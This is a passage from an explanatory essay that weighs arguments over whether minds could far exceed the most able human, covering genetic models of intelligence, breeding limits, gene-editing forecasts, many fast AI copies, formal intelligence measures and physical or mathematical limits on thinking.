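Cegłowski also argues that a genius working alone can't do much, because power comes from people working together. Yudkowsky's reply to Chollet gives an example of one person beating a large group. In 1999 Garry Kasparov, then the world chess champion, won a game against thousands of people who discussed their moves online with the help of four strong players. Yudkowsky blames the low bandwidth of speech, which prevents a thousand brains from working as one large brain. This could also weaken the multiplying claim, since many copies of a machine von Neumann might be just as bad at pooling their thoughts. MIRI expects machines to do better, because one copy could pass a new skill directly to the others without explaining it in words.

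## Genes and brains: why some people are so much abler

A genius's brain might have a better design than other people's, or the same design with fewer faults. Only a better design would be much evidence that engineers could improve it further.

### Hsu's calculation

The physicist Stephen Hsu estimated how able a person could be with only the gene variants that people already carry. He used an additive genetic model and reasoned in four steps:

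1. About 10,000 places in the genome affect cognitive ability. At each one a person has either a favourable or an unfavourable variant, and all the variants have equally large effects.
2. People inherit these variants more or less independently, so the number of favourable ones follows a bell curve. Its SD is roughly the square root of the number of places, √10,000 = 100 variants.
3. A genius at +6 SD, where Hsu puts von Neumann, therefore has about 600 more favourable variants than the average person.
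4. A person with all 10,000 favourable variants would be at about 10,000/100 = +100 SD.

In a popular version for Nautilus, Hsu put this as "IQs of order 1,000", though he doubted that IQ scores mean anything in that range. Chance would never produce such a person. If each favourable variant had a probability of one half, the odds against inheriting all of them would run to more than 3,000 digits, and only about 100 billion people have ever lived.

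Hsu's round numbers are slightly inconsistent, but the errors cancel out. The average person already has half of the 10,000 favourable variants, so only 5,000 are left to gain. The exact SD is also half of Hsu's figure, √(10,000 × ½ × ½) = 50 variants, so the maximum is still 5,000 / 50 = +100 SD.

The frequency of the variants matters much more. Elsewhere in the same notes, Hsu argues that most unfavourable variants are uncommon because natural selection removes them, and he gives 10% as an example. At that frequency, the average person has 1,000 unfavourable variants, with an SD of √(10,000 × 0.1 × 0.9) = 30. Someone with none would be at 1,000/30, or about +33 SD. Changing this one assumption to a value that Hsu himself prefers therefore lowers his maximum by two thirds.

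For N places and an unfavourable variant with frequency p, the maximum in SDs is

Np / √(Np(1 − p)) = √(Np / (1 − p)).

With N = 10,000, this gives:

| Frequency of unfavourable variants | Average number per person | One SD, in variants | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5,000 | 50 | +100 SD |
| 10% | 1,000 | 30 | +33 SD |
| 1% | 100 | 10 | +10 SD |

At a frequency of 1%, the maximum is not far above von Neumann's supposed +6 SD.

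The figure of 10,000 is also uncertain. Hsu compared the genomes of several thousand people and estimated that two people have about 40 more genetic differences for each SD between them in ability. That implies roughly 10,000 variants if their frequency is between 10% and 20%. But any two people in the sample differed at about 261,000 of the tested sites, and even after averaging over many pairs, the random error was 50 to 100 differences, larger than the estimate itself. Hsu therefore treats 10,000 as closer to an upper bound, since a much larger number of variants would have produced a clear signal.

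Hsu reports that studies of more than 100,000 people had found no variant that changed IQ by even one point, so one SD, or 15 points, must correspond to at least 15 variants of equal effect. The formula above equals the number of variants in one SD divided by (1 − p), which gives a rough lower bound of +15 SD for the maximum. This bound doesn't cover variants too rare for such studies to detect. Still, if the effects of variants add up, the human gene pool probably contains enough variation to produce someone much abler than von Neumann.

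The calculation also treats all differences in ability as genetic. Heritability is the share of the variation in a trait that comes from genetic differences, and Hsu puts it at 50% to 80% for intelligence among people with reasonably good upbringings. The genetic SD is then 71% to 89% of the total SD, which lowers a maximum of +33 to between +24 and +30. The genetic share can be much smaller in poor conditions. Raw scores on some tests rose by as much as 30 points over about a century, and Hsu explains this mainly by schooling, which averaged about seven years for American adults in 1900, and nutrition.

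### Whether the effects add up

Studies of families support the additive model for ordinary people. In figures that Hsu reproduces, the IQs of identical twins raised apart correlate at 0.77, those of full siblings raised together at 0.47, and those of unrelated children adopted into the same family at 0.05. The resemblance is roughly proportional to the share of genes they have in common, as the model predicts. Simons, Bullaughey and colleagues also note that researchers have searched hard for interactions between variants in human data and found very few (*A population genetic interpretation of GWAS findings for human quantitative traits*, 2017).

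Hsu explains why such interactions would be hard to see even if they were common. If each of two variants has a frequency of 10%, only 1% of people have both, so an interaction between them contributes little to the differences between people. He describes biology as "linear combinations of nonlinear gadgets", and thinks people mostly have the same gadgets in different combinations. This is a good reason to trust the additive model within the human range, but the model may fail for a genome that nobody has had, because interactions that hardly matter today might matter a lot there.

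Hill, Goddard and Visscher (2008), in *Data and Theory Point to Mainly Additive Genetic Variance for Complex Traits*, looked for interactions between genetic variants in maize. Interactions should be easier to see in the descendants of a cross between two inbred lines, because every variant that differs between the lines has a frequency of one half. Additive effects accounted for about 50% of the genetic variation in the yield of such crosses, compared with 57% in ordinary maize populations, though Hill and colleagues call these comparisons inconclusive. Hansen (2013) describes a consensus that interactions have only small and temporary effects on selective breeding, but cites work showing that they matter when they follow a systematic pattern, for example when each favourable variant weakens the effect of the next.

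Critics of genetic enhancement have proposed one such pattern. Suppose some property of neurons works best at 10 SDs above the population average, and the loss of ability is the square of the distance from that value. The average person then loses 10² = 100 units. Someone 1 SD higher loses 81 and someone 2 SDs higher loses 64, so the gains from each step are almost constant, at 19 and 17. The loss falls to zero at 10 SDs, but it is 100 again at 20 SDs and 529 at 33 SDs. If an engineer switched every variant to the version that helps people today, the resulting person could be far less able than average.

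Simons and colleagues offer a model in which this kind of overshoot is likely. It assumes that selection favours a middle value of each trait, and so removes rare variants whether they raise the trait or lower it. The model fits the genetic data on height and body mass index well, but they did not test it on intelligence. If the model also held for this trait, about half of the rare variants would increase intelligence. With 10,000 variants at a frequency of 10%, simply adding their effects would give an even higher maximum, 5,000/30 or about +167 SD. But reaching it would mean combining thousands of rare variants that selection has been removing, often because of their effects on other traits.

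A similar objection to Hsu, from the biologist PZ Myers, appears in Slate Star Codex's *Myers' Race Car Versus The General Fitness Factor* (2016). Myers compares Hsu to a novice who wants to design a car for speed alone and learns that almost every component affects speed, but that all those components have other jobs too. Myers takes Hsu's figure of 10,000 to be half of all human genes, but Hsu was counting variants, and a single gene can contain several. The objection still holds, because many variants affect more than one trait. However, Hsu notes that people with higher test scores tend to live longer, even after researchers account for social status. That would be surprising if most of the variants that raise intelligence also did serious harm to other traits.

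### What breeders have achieved

Breeding records show whether genetic effects keep adding up once breeders have pushed plants and animals far beyond their original range. In Illinois, breeders have selected maize for high or low oil content for more than 100 generations. Hsu quotes the geneticist James Crow, who put the gap between the high and low strains at about 32 times the original standard deviation. The strains moved in opposite directions, so neither covered that whole distance.

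According to *Quantitative Genetics in the Genomics Era*, the low strains levelled off when they had almost no oil left, while the high strains kept changing. After about 50 generations, the strains still responded when breeders reversed the direction of selection, so they still had plenty of genetic variation. A later analysis found at least 50 regions of the genome that contributed to the gap between the high and low strains, each accounting for no more than 2% of it.

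Chickens changed even more. Wild hens lay about one egg a month, while farm hens lay almost one a day, a rate Hsu doubts any wild hen ever matched. *How to Make Superbabies*, a 2025 essay in favour of editing the genes of human embryos, estimates that chickens bred for meat are about 40 standard deviations heavier than their wild ancestors. Most of this change came from combining existing genetic variants, not from new mutations.

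These results are strong evidence that the best individual in a population can fall far short of what the population's gene pool allows. But an organism can produce more eggs, meat or oil by devoting fewer resources to everything else, and farmers make up for the loss with food and protection. According to the essay itself, meat chickens are not especially healthy. Reasoning probably depends more on many parts working well together, so running speed is a better comparison.

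*Genetic improvement of speed across distance categories in thoroughbred racehorses* (Sharman and Wilson, 2023) found that inherited speed was still rising among racehorses in Great Britain. Racehorses had seemed for decades to have stopped getting faster, and some researchers had concluded that the breed had reached a limit. The study analysed 692,534 performances by 76,960 horses and used pedigrees to separate inherited speed from training and other influences. Inherited speed rose by 0.009 yards per second each year in sprints and 0.001 in long races. A sprinting racehorse covers about 18 yards per second, so the gain in sprints is only about 0.05% a year.

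Sharman and Wilson attribute the slow progress mainly to long generations and low heritability, which they put at 12% for sprints and 7% for long races. Breeders may also select for speed less strictly than people assumed, since they use only the top 2% to 6% of stallions but around half of the mares. Racehorses are therefore no longer good evidence that selection reaches a limit, but they aren't good evidence for Hsu either, because nobody has bred a horse dozens of standard deviations faster than its ancestors.

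### Grace's rocket cars

Hsu's maximum, even if right, applies only to the human design. Katja Grace (2015), in *Making or breaking a thinking machine*, argues that differences between people reveal very little about how hard it is to improve a design. She was answering the claim that AI will pass quickly through the human range because the brains of the least and most able people are nearly identical. Some readers infer this from the short distance between the village idiot and Einstein on Yudkowsky's chart.

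Grace imagines a yard full of rocket cars that look the same but have top speeds ranging from a bare crawl to a few hundred miles an hour. Their owner is building a car from scratch and expects that once it can crawl, it will soon be as fast as the fast ones. But a slow rocket car may only have a broken fuel tank, which someone could repair in an afternoon, while getting from the first crawling car to a rocket car takes something like two centuries of design. She adds that a dead brain can closely resemble a living one, yet AI passed the level of a dead human years ago and did not quickly surpass living humans.

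Evolution would produce a wide range of human ability simply because harmful mutations keep appearing. Selection removes them faster as they accumulate, so the number each person carries settles where removals balance new arrivals. Suppose that each child has 2.2 new harmful mutations on average, and that each one reduces a carrier's expected number of children by 1%. Selection then removes 1% of the load in each generation, and the load stops growing at 220 mutations per person, where 1% of it equals 2.2. The number varies between people with an SD of about √220 ≈ 15. If many of these mutations affect the brain, people will differ in ability. This calculation doesn't depend on how hard it is to design a better brain, so the range of human ability can't be used to work out that difficulty.

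On Grace's argument, genius is poor evidence that the design of the human brain is easy to improve, though it could still be easy. The one exception she allows is if the harm done by a typical mutation were closely related to the difficulty of designing a slightly better brain. AI Impacts adds that genius would be stronger evidence if human intelligence had been rising quickly through new features of the brain. Comparing humans with chimpanzees is more useful here than comparing ordinary people with Einstein. Hsu notes that two people differ at about one in 1,000 places in the genome, and a person and a chimpanzee at about one in 100. Some of those extra differences presumably did change the design, with large effects, but the improvements they brought led up to the human level, and similar ones might not continue beyond it.

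Hsu and Grace draw opposite conclusions from much the same biology. If people differ mostly in how many harmful variants they carry, a person with none could be more able than anyone who has ever lived. That would be a real but limited form of the exceeding claim, because a brain of the ordinary human type could then do better than von Neumann's. Engineers who reproduced the human design without its faults would also get a machine more able than any human. But this would not help them find a better design or judge how much better one could be.

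### How much of the difference is damage

The evidence that harmful variants explain ordinary differences in ability is mixed. Hsu found that pairs of people who were both below average in ability or height had more genetic differences between them than pairs who were both above average, as one would expect if rare variants tend to be harmful. For example, with 10,000 variants, two people with 1,100 harmful ones each would differ at about 1,960 places, and two people with 900 each at about 1,640. But Hsu's finding comes from the same small, noisy sample as his estimate of 10,000 variants.

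*The effect of paternal age on offspring intelligence and personality* (Arslan, Penke and colleagues, 2013) tested the idea using fathers' ages. A child has about 60 to 70 new mutations, of which only about 2.2 are harmful by the estimate used above. The total rises by about two for each year of the father's age. If new mutations lower intelligence, the children of older fathers should score slightly lower than their parents' abilities would predict.

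The researchers studied 1,898 pairs of twins in Minnesota. Older fathers had children with higher scores, but when the researchers accounted for the parents' IQs, the relationship turned negative, as they had predicted. This negative relationship was not robust and disappeared when they included other factors. They concluded that any real effect explained less than 1% of the variation.

This is only weak evidence against a large role for mutation load, because the test could hardly have detected a big effect. A father who is 20 years older passes on about 40 more mutations, of which just over one would be harmful. If people already carry hundreds of harmful mutations from earlier generations, one more makes very little difference.

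Studies of severe disability gave clearer results. According to Arslan and colleagues, by 2013 researchers had linked more than 300 rare mutations to major effects on intellectual ability. In one small study, new mutations explained up to 55% of cases of intellectual disability with no family history and no wider syndrome. A single mutation can therefore do great damage, but this doesn't show that geniuses differ from average people by having fewer harmful mutations. In another small study, patients with a greater number of rare DNA duplications and deletions had lower intelligence scores, but two larger studies of the general population did not find this relationship.

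Other studies traced much of the genetic variation in intelligence to common variants, which are unlikely to be new harmful mutations. This is evidence against the simplest version of the mutation-load theory. The theory could still hold if many of the common variants are old and very slightly harmful, or if they are close to rare harmful ones. Either way, the common variants don't look like improvements to the brain's design, since each has a tiny effect and all occur in people with the same basic brain.

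### The forecasts for gene editing

Gene editing could in principle test how far the additive model holds. *How to Make Superbabies* forecasts that choosing the best of 10 embryos would give a child an IQ about 6 points above the parents' average, less than half the 15 or more that Hsu predicted in *Nautilus*. Choosing from more embryos soon stops helping much, and the best of 500 would gain only about 12 points. Edits have no such limit, because each one adds its own effect, and the essay forecasts that 500 edits would add about 50 points.

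One of the essay's writers later reported that the forecast for 500 edits had risen to about 85 points after they corrected two mistakes and adopted a better genetic predictor. Critics had two main objections to such forecasts.

One objection is that many variants are associated with intelligence but do not cause it. A variant may just be near the causal one on the chromosome, in which case editing it would not change intelligence. Or it may act through the parents. A gene that makes people more attentive parents would raise their children's scores, and the children would often inherit it, but adding it to an embryo would not make that child's parents more attentive.

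Comparisons within families help with the second problem. Siblings have the same parents but inherit different variants by chance, so if a genetic difference between them predicts a difference in their scores, the link is much less likely to reflect how their parents raised them. One of the essay's writers estimated that about 18% of the effect is indirect, but acknowledged that published estimates vary widely. One critic guessed that two thirds of the associations are not causal. If so, the original 50 points would shrink to about 17, before any correction for exaggerated effects.

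The other objection is that the additive model may fail at extremes. About 95% of people have IQs between 70 and 130, so a model can fit almost everyone and still be badly wrong at 185, the IQ an average child would have with 85 extra points. Supporters cite Shawn Bradley, a former basketball player who is 7 feet 6 inches tall, about 7 SDs above the mean. His genetic score for height is also extremely high, so the additive model works for at least one person that far from average. Critics reply that height may be simpler than intelligence, since a body can get taller by growing more of the same tissue.

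A defender of gene editing conceded that overshoot would almost certainly be a problem far outside the human range, but maintained that the additive model works well within it. The essay itself advises against going much beyond natural variation in the first generation. So both sides agree that current data can't establish a maximum such as +33 SD. Even a successful experiment with 500 edits would confirm the model only up to about +6 SD, roughly where Hsu places von Neumann. That experiment isn't possible yet, because editing an embryo directly allows only perhaps five changes.

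### Why clever people don't make themselves cleverer

The economist Bryan Caplan, writing on Econlib (2013), saw no reason to expect superintelligence from any source. He pointed out that adults with high IQs don't become more intelligent over time, not even those who spend their lives studying intelligence. He also argued that self-reinforcing processes always level off in the real world.

Some readers replied that people do make themselves more capable, with pencils, computers and better ways of studying. Others accepted Caplan's observation but answered, as MIRI answers Cegłowski, that a program could modify itself in ways that people can't. The second reply is stronger, since better tools don't raise anyone's IQ. One reader also noted, correctly, that a process can go very far before it levels off, but this doesn't show that self-improvement would.

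A reader named Carl gave the most detailed reply, which doesn't rely on self-improvement. He argued that pushing features that already vary among people far enough would lead beyond the human range. Nobody has all the gene variants that raise intelligence. Intelligence also varies with brain size and the number of neurons devoted to particular tasks, and a brain with ten times as many neurons would be far outside anything observed.

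This answers Caplan, because it replaces an attempt by clever people to improve themselves with an ordinary project of research and engineering. But how much that project could achieve depends on how strongly each feature is related to ability, and for brain size the relationship is weak. Arslan and colleagues give a correlation of only 0.10 to 0.20 between intelligence and head circumference, a rough measure of brain size. On those figures, someone whose head circumference was 6 SDs above average would be expected to score only 0.6 to 1.2 SDs above average in intelligence, or 9 to 18 IQ points.

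The standard deviation of human brain size is roughly 10% of the mean, so a brain ten times the average size would be about 90 SDs above the mean. Extrapolating linearly from a correlation of 0.2 between brain size and intelligence would put its intelligence 18 SDs above the mean. That prediction isn't credible, because it extends a weak relationship far beyond the data, and elephants show that a large brain is not enough. Carl's general point still holds, but it is much stronger evidence that intelligence can go somewhat beyond the human range than that it can go far beyond it.

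Brains also face limits unrelated to how well they are designed for thinking. Besides the slow signals and narrow birth canal that Muehlhauser pointed out, the brain has to run on about 20 watts, which must come from food. For most of human history, extra intelligence that used more energy than it helped to gather would have been a disadvantage. A machine can be as large as a building and use as much electricity as someone is willing to pay for.

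Another of Caplan's readers, Eelco Hoogendoorn, thought these limits would not matter much. He argued that neurons work with single molecules, at an energy efficiency silicon chips could not approach, so any attempt to surpass the brain would soon run into physical limits. He expected superhuman intelligence to come sooner from a giant engineered brain in a vat than from transistors. A different reader extrapolated the trend in computing and estimated that chips would need two or three more decades to match the brain's efficiency.

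Efficiency, however, determines how much energy a machine needs to think, not how well it can think. A machine that uses 1,000 times as much energy as a brain for the same work needs only 20 kilowatts to match one person.

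## Theoretical limits on minds better than the best human

Twenty kilowatts is little power for a mind of von Neumann's ability, so anyone who built one such machine would probably want many more. According to the multiplying claim, they could have many and run each one faster than a brain. How much this would achieve depends on how much of intellectual work consists of thinking.

### Speed, copies and memory

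The number of copies that could run depends on what delayed the first machine. If its designers had known the right program for years but couldn't afford the hardware, the first copy would use nearly all their computing power. If they already had the hardware but lacked the program, they could run many copies as soon as they found it. Current AI is closer to the second case, because training a model takes far more computing power than running one copy of it, and the same chips can do both.

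The best-known forecast of this kind comes from Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), he supposes that the chips used to train a powerful model could run millions of copies of it, each 10 to 100 times as fast as a person and smarter than a Nobel laureate in most relevant fields. He calls this a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), he raises their ability, imagining 50 million people who are all much more capable than any Nobel laureate, statesman or technologist. According to Fortune (2026), he thinks such a country might be the most serious threat to national security in a century. The 2024 version is roughly the multiplying claim, but the 2026 version also assumes the exceeding claim, which no number of copies can support.

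A copy of a trained program starts with everything the original has learned, so it would not need the two decades of schooling and tutoring that von Neumann did. Yampolskiy (2017), in *The Singularity May Be Near*, adds that programs can work without sleep.

Memory is harder to classify. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (Chilson and Schwitzgebel, 2026) lists very limited working memory, slow reading and fast forgetting among human weaknesses. Notebooks and libraries make up for some of this. But people can notice a connection between two results only if they have both in mind at about the same time, and nobody has time to learn every field. A machine that remembered the whole scientific literature might have ideas that no expert would have had, even if it reasoned no better about any single page, and that would be enough for a modest form of the exceeding claim.

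The computer scientist Toby Walsh (2016) objects in *The Singularity May Never Be Near* that speed isn't intelligence, since a dog that thinks faster is still unlikely to play chess. Yampolskiy replies that nobody has tried the experiment on a simulated dog with thousands of years to practise. He also points out that the Intel 286, a computer chip from the 1980s, was too slow to recognise live speech, while a faster chip could do it. The chip example is the stronger argument, because enough extra speed can turn failure into success on any task with a deadline. The multiplying claim starts with a genius, so it doesn't depend on whether a faster dog could learn chess.

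Yudkowsky and MIRI concede that research also involves waiting. In *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, published on The Technium, the technology writer Kevin Kelly uses "thinkism" for the belief that only a lack of intelligence holds progress back. He argues that cells take time to grow and that simulations help less than one might hope. A simulation runs faster than the real thing only because it leaves something out, and researchers then have to check against the real thing whether the omission mattered.

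Some thinking also has to happen in order. A mathematician can't start the second step of a proof before knowing the result of the first, so extra copies of the mathematician don't help there, although faster ones do. And copies of one mind tend to have the same ideas. A thousand von Neumanns would share his gaps in topology, and many of them would try the same approach first.

To see how these brakes interact, suppose that a project would take one genius ten years. One year goes on waiting for experiments, three on thinking in which each step depends on the last, and six on thinking that several people could share. Now give the project to 1,000 copies of a machine with the same ability, each thinking 50 times as fast. Because of duplicated effort, let their joint output grow only with the square root of their number, so that 1,000 copies do the work of about 32. The project then takes

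1 + 3/50 + 6/(50 × 32) ≈ 1.06 years.

Nine years of thinking have shrunk to about 23 days, but the whole project is only about nine times as fast, because the experiments still take a year. Raising the number of copies to a million would save little more than a day. Choosing better experiments that took half as long would save six months.

The copies would do much more good on separate projects. If each took its own ten-year project, they would finish all 1,000 after 1 + 9/50 = 1.18 years, or about 14 months. That assumes 1,000 laboratories and 1,000 projects worth doing.

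The result depends mostly on the assumed share of time spent waiting. In pure mathematics that share may be close to zero, which would make the same team about 140 times as fast as the lone genius. If a medical project has to follow patients for five of its ten years, no amount of thinking could make it twice as fast. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2024) applies the same rule to algorithms: if nine tenths of the component processes can speed up and the rest cannot, the whole becomes at most ten times as fast.

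Amodei accepts most of this. In economics, the marginal returns to labour or land are the extra output from adding a little more of it while everything else stays fixed. Amodei proposes to study the "marginal returns to intelligence" in the same way. He lists five things that can make those returns small: the pace of the outside world, missing data, problems too complex or chaotic for anyone to predict, human institutions, and the laws of physics. Particle physicists, for example, have plenty of theories but too little data to choose between them. Arena Magazine's *Life, Liberty, and Superintelligence* concludes that a powerful AI would have to search for the recipe for a room-temperature superconductor, as people do, rather than simply know it.

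Amodei still finds it implausible that more intelligence would add very little, and says he can think of hundreds of problems on which a large group of very smart people would drastically speed up progress. He guesses that AI could fit 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into 5 to 10. That tenfold gain is far below the speed of the individual AI copies, because he expects other factors to limit progress.

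Some readers objected that he gives no reason why AI should stop near the level of the best people. Much more capable machines might get around bottlenecks that stop a million geniuses. The exceeding claim concerns whether such machines are possible.

### A formal maximum

IQ doesn't keep its meaning beyond the human range, so testing whether a mind could exceed the best human requires a different measure. Legg and Hutter (2007) proposed one in *Universal Intelligence*. They define intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and formalize each part of the definition mathematically.

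The agent and its environment take turns. The agent acts, and the environment returns an observation and a reward. An environment can be any world whose behaviour, including the odds of its chance events, a computer program could specify, provided that the total reward stays within a fixed bound. The intelligence of an agent π is then

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ),

where the sum runs over every such environment μ. V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment. K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment, so each additional bit halves its weight.

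The weights are necessary because there are infinitely many environments, and equal positive weights would have an infinite sum. Legg and Hutter give simpler environments more weight because of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits. Intelligence tests rely on the same principle. Asked to continue 2, 4, 6, 8, almost everyone answers 10. But the formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also produces those four numbers for k = 1 to 4, and it gives 58 for k = 5. Both answers fit the data, so 10 is the intelligent answer only because we prefer the simpler rule.

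Specialized systems score badly on this measure. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue gets a very low score because chess is one environment among infinitely many, and the machine is useless in the rest. A crude program that keeps a table of which actions have worked would score higher.

By construction, an ideal agent called AIXI has the highest possible score, Υ. At every step, AIXI considers all the environments that could have produced its observations so far, giving simpler ones more weight. It then works through all possible futures in each environment and takes the action with the highest expected reward.

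So there is a maximum, but we can't calculate how far humans are below it. No program can calculate K for every environment, because some candidate programs run forever and there is no general way to tell which. AIXI therefore can't be run, and Legg and Hutter add that its calculations would be hopelessly long even if K were known. The human score is also unknown. They suggest that it may not be very high compared with that of some learning algorithms, because much of the brain specialises in handling the human senses, but say that only experiments could tell. Even if we knew the gap between humans and AIXI, we still wouldn't know how far machines could exceed humans, because that depends on the best agent someone could build, which the formula doesn't identify.

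The weights also depend on the programming language used for the descriptions. Suppose one agent has expected rewards of 1, 0.5 and 0 in three environments, and a second has 0, 0.5 and 1. If the environments' shortest descriptions are 1, 2 and 3 bits long, their weights are 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, so the first agent scores 0.625 and the second 0.25. In a language that reverses the three lengths, the scores swap. The maximum score is 0.875 in both languages, so the first agent is 0.25 below the maximum in one and 0.625 below it in the other.

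Legg and Hutter expect the choice of language to matter little for highly intelligent machines, as long as the language is simple. Jan Leike and Hutter later proved in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) that without that restriction, Legg and Hutter's measure of intelligence is entirely subjective.

### Complexity, chaos and scarce data

For some problems, mathematicians have proved limits that hold for every possible mind. A reader made this point in a comment on Kaura's blog post *There are no free lunches, but organic lunches are super expensive*, using sorting as an example. Each comparison of two items has only two outcomes, so sorting a million items by comparing pairs takes at least about 18.5 million comparisons in the worst case. Merge sort, which von Neumann devised in 1945, never needs more than about 19 million, so no mind could reduce its worst-case number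 of comparisons by more than 3%.

Other problems are so hard that extra ability makes little difference. Walsh points out that even exponential improvement in machines won't overcome some of them, and that no improvement will solve the undecidable ones. If the only known method is to try every combination, the time a problem takes can double with every item added to it. A machine 1,000 times as fast can then handle only about ten more items in the same time, because 2^10 ≈ 1,000. Walsh concedes that these results mostly describe the worst case, and that AI often does well with approximate methods, though for some problems even good approximations are out of reach. Yampolskiy answers that a machine need not solve impossible problems to be superintelligent, since there are plenty of solvable ones at every level of difficulty. He seems right, but his suggestion that quantum computers could get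 around these limits is less convincing. They can't solve undecidable problems either, and few experts expect them to make the hardest searches easy.

Chaos similarly limits prediction. In a chaotic system, small errors in the starting measurements grow exponentially. If the error in a forecast doubled every two days, instruments 1,000 times as accurate would extend the forecast by about ten doublings, or 20 days. A more intelligent forecaster using the old instruments would gain nothing if existing methods already extracted all the information in the data. Noise also limits what an observer can infer. Even a brilliant observer would need around 10,000 tosses to tell a coin that lands heads 51% of the time from a fair one.

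People disagree much more about how far a superior mind could get with very little data. In Yudkowsky's story *That Alien Message* (2008), a civilization of unusually intelligent humans receives a message in the flickering of the stars. They learn that their world is a simulation, and from a few frames they work out a good deal about the slow-thinking beings who run it. The humans represent an AI, and the slow beings represent us. Yudkowsky claims that an ideal reasoner watching a falling apple through a webcam would be considering general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, by the third frame, though he allows that it might still consider Newton's theory more likely.

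A physicist who blogs as titotal disputed this in *Could a superintelligence deduce general relativity from a falling apple?* (2023), arguing that everyday objects in a short video give no hint of relativity and that much simpler theories would explain the frames. A rough calculation supports this argument. Near the Earth's surface, relativity corrects Newton's theory by less than one part in a billion, or less than a nanometre over a one-metre fall. One pixel of the video might cover a millimetre, a million times as much. Practically none of the millions of bits of data in the frames would therefore favour one theory of gravity over the other.

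Yudkowsky's careful version still holds, because a mind can list a theory as a possibility without evidence. The mathematics of curved space existed decades before Einstein used it, and a mind that went through simple theories in order might reach his early, though it couldn't know that the theory was true. The delay between the evidence and the theory is a more realistic measure of how much a better mind could improve on Einstein. Riemann described curved spaces in 1854, and astronomers reported in 1859 that Mercury's orbit didn't fit Newton's laws, but Einstein finished general relativity only in 1915. A much better theorist might have saved some decades. Kaura, who takes a similar middle position, doubts that a realistic thinker could infer the universe from one pebble, but argues that an AI that knew enough to be useful could get a lot further than people can predict.

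### Whether people are already universal

The physicist David Deutsch rejects the claim that machines could be much more intelligent than the best humans. In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), he argues that people are universal explainers, able to understand anything that can be understood. He compares them to universal computers. Given enough time and memory, a simple universal computer can run any program that a more elaborate one can, so computers above that threshold differ only in speed and memory. Deutsch thinks that minds have a similar threshold and that humans have crossed it. In his view, a machine could have more speed and memory than a person, but people can use computers to add to their own, so no mind would be beyond human understanding.

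The part about computers is well established, and the part about explanations is a conjecture. Even if both are true, universality concerns what a mind could do eventually. Kelly makes this point about computers when he argues that silicon may be bad at imitating brains. He says machines are equivalent only if one ignores time, and in practice time limits what a machine can do. The same is true of people. Someone who carried out programs by hand would be universal, but at one operation a second they would need about 32 years to do what a machine doing a billion operations a second does in one second.

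A better method can also save more time than any realistic gain in speed, so two universal minds could differ enormously in what they discover in a lifetime. Deutsch could call this a difference of speed, and on his terms the claim that machines could exceed human minds would then be false. But that would make little practical difference, since a machine that discovered in an afternoon what would take people 10,000 years would be as hard to compete with as one whose thoughts people could never understand.

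### Where the limits might lie

Walsh's objection is more modest. He sees little reason to think that the limit on intelligence is far above the human level, though he also sees no reason to think that humans are at or close to it, and in 2016 he expected machines to surpass humans within 30 or 40 years. Complex systems, he says, sometimes have limits that nobody would have guessed from physics, such as the 100 to 250 stable relationships that a human social group seems to allow. Kelly goes further and asks why humans could not be at the maximum already.

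Yampolskiy replies to Walsh that the limits may be too distant to matter in practice, and that shrinking improvements can still add up without end. For example, the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + … grows beyond any number, although its terms keep shrinking. This is correct, but it gives little support for superintelligence, because growth without an upper limit can still become too slow to matter in practice. The sum takes 12,367 terms to pass 10 and more than 270 million to pass 20.

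Better evidence against Kelly's suggestion is that human brains evolved under constraints an engineer could ignore. Kaura notes that neurons in the cortex are already close to the size at which random misfiring would make them unreliable, so evolution can't fit in many more by shrinking them. Besides fitting in the skull and running on limited energy, the brain also had to help people win allies and mates in small groups, where being likeable was sometimes an easier way to benefit from intelligence than having it oneself.

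Kelly and Hoel expect other trade-offs to impose limits instead. Kelly cites the engineer's maxim that nobody can optimise every dimension at once, and Hoel appeals to "no free lunch", the principle that a gain in one skill costs something in another. Under the mathematical theorem of that name, all problem-solving methods do equally well when averaged over every possible problem. Most of those problems have no pattern, whereas the real world is full of patterns. The theorem is therefore a good reason to prefer a weighting like Legg and Hutter's, but it gives little reason to expect that machines can't be better at most things people care about. Kaura adds that people with one strong ability tend to have others, which is the opposite of what strong trade-offs would produce, and that a program could switch between styles of thinking, whereas a brain has to compromise between them.

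These arguments make it unlikely that human intelligence is the maximum possible. They don't resolve Walsh's objection, because a mind free of every handicap on the list might be a little better than von Neumann's or vastly better.

### The lack of a single scale

Kelly's objection is more radical. He argues that "smarter than humans" means nothing, because intelligence is a mixture of many abilities. A squirrel, for example, can remember where it hid several thousand acorns. No one, he says, can rank a parrot, a dolphin, an octopus and a gorilla by intelligence. He expects machines to surpass people in many respects, but he doesn't expect any single machine to do everything better.

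Chilson and Schwitzgebel give the most careful version of the argument. They treat intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments. There are very many possible goals and environments and no natural way to classify and weight them, so any overall score is arbitrary. One formula might rate a system at 3.56, and an equally reasonable one might give a very different result. Human intelligence looks general partly because people judge it by tasks that suit them, and they would do badly on tests designed to suit dolphins. Chilson and Schwitzgebel expect AI to remain a "strange intelligence", superhuman at some things and worse than a child at others, a pattern they already see in present systems.

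Garfinkel, Brundage and seven colleagues had mocked the simpler versions of this objection years earlier in *On the Impossibility of Supersized Machines* (2017), a spoof dated 1 April that offers seven proofs that no machine can ever be larger than a human. One is that "human-level largeness" is meaningless, because it might refer to height, weight, volume, or the logarithm of girth times the square of height, and any machine will be larger on some measures and smaller on others. Garfinkel and colleagues grant that lamp posts exceed humans in narrow dimensions. Another proof is that humans already have universal largeness, since they can stand on a chair or on each other's shoulders, so no machine could really be larger. The paper names no opponents, but the first proof has the same form as Kelly's argument and the second resembles Deutsch's.

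The joke does refute the inference that no machine could be more intelligent than humans because intelligence has no single measure. Size has no single measure either, but a cargo ship is larger than a person because it is larger on practically all of them. In the same way, a machine that was better than every human at nearly every intellectual task would be superintelligent, even without an overall score. And people's ability to extend themselves without any fixed limit does not prevent something else from being far ahead of them at any given time.

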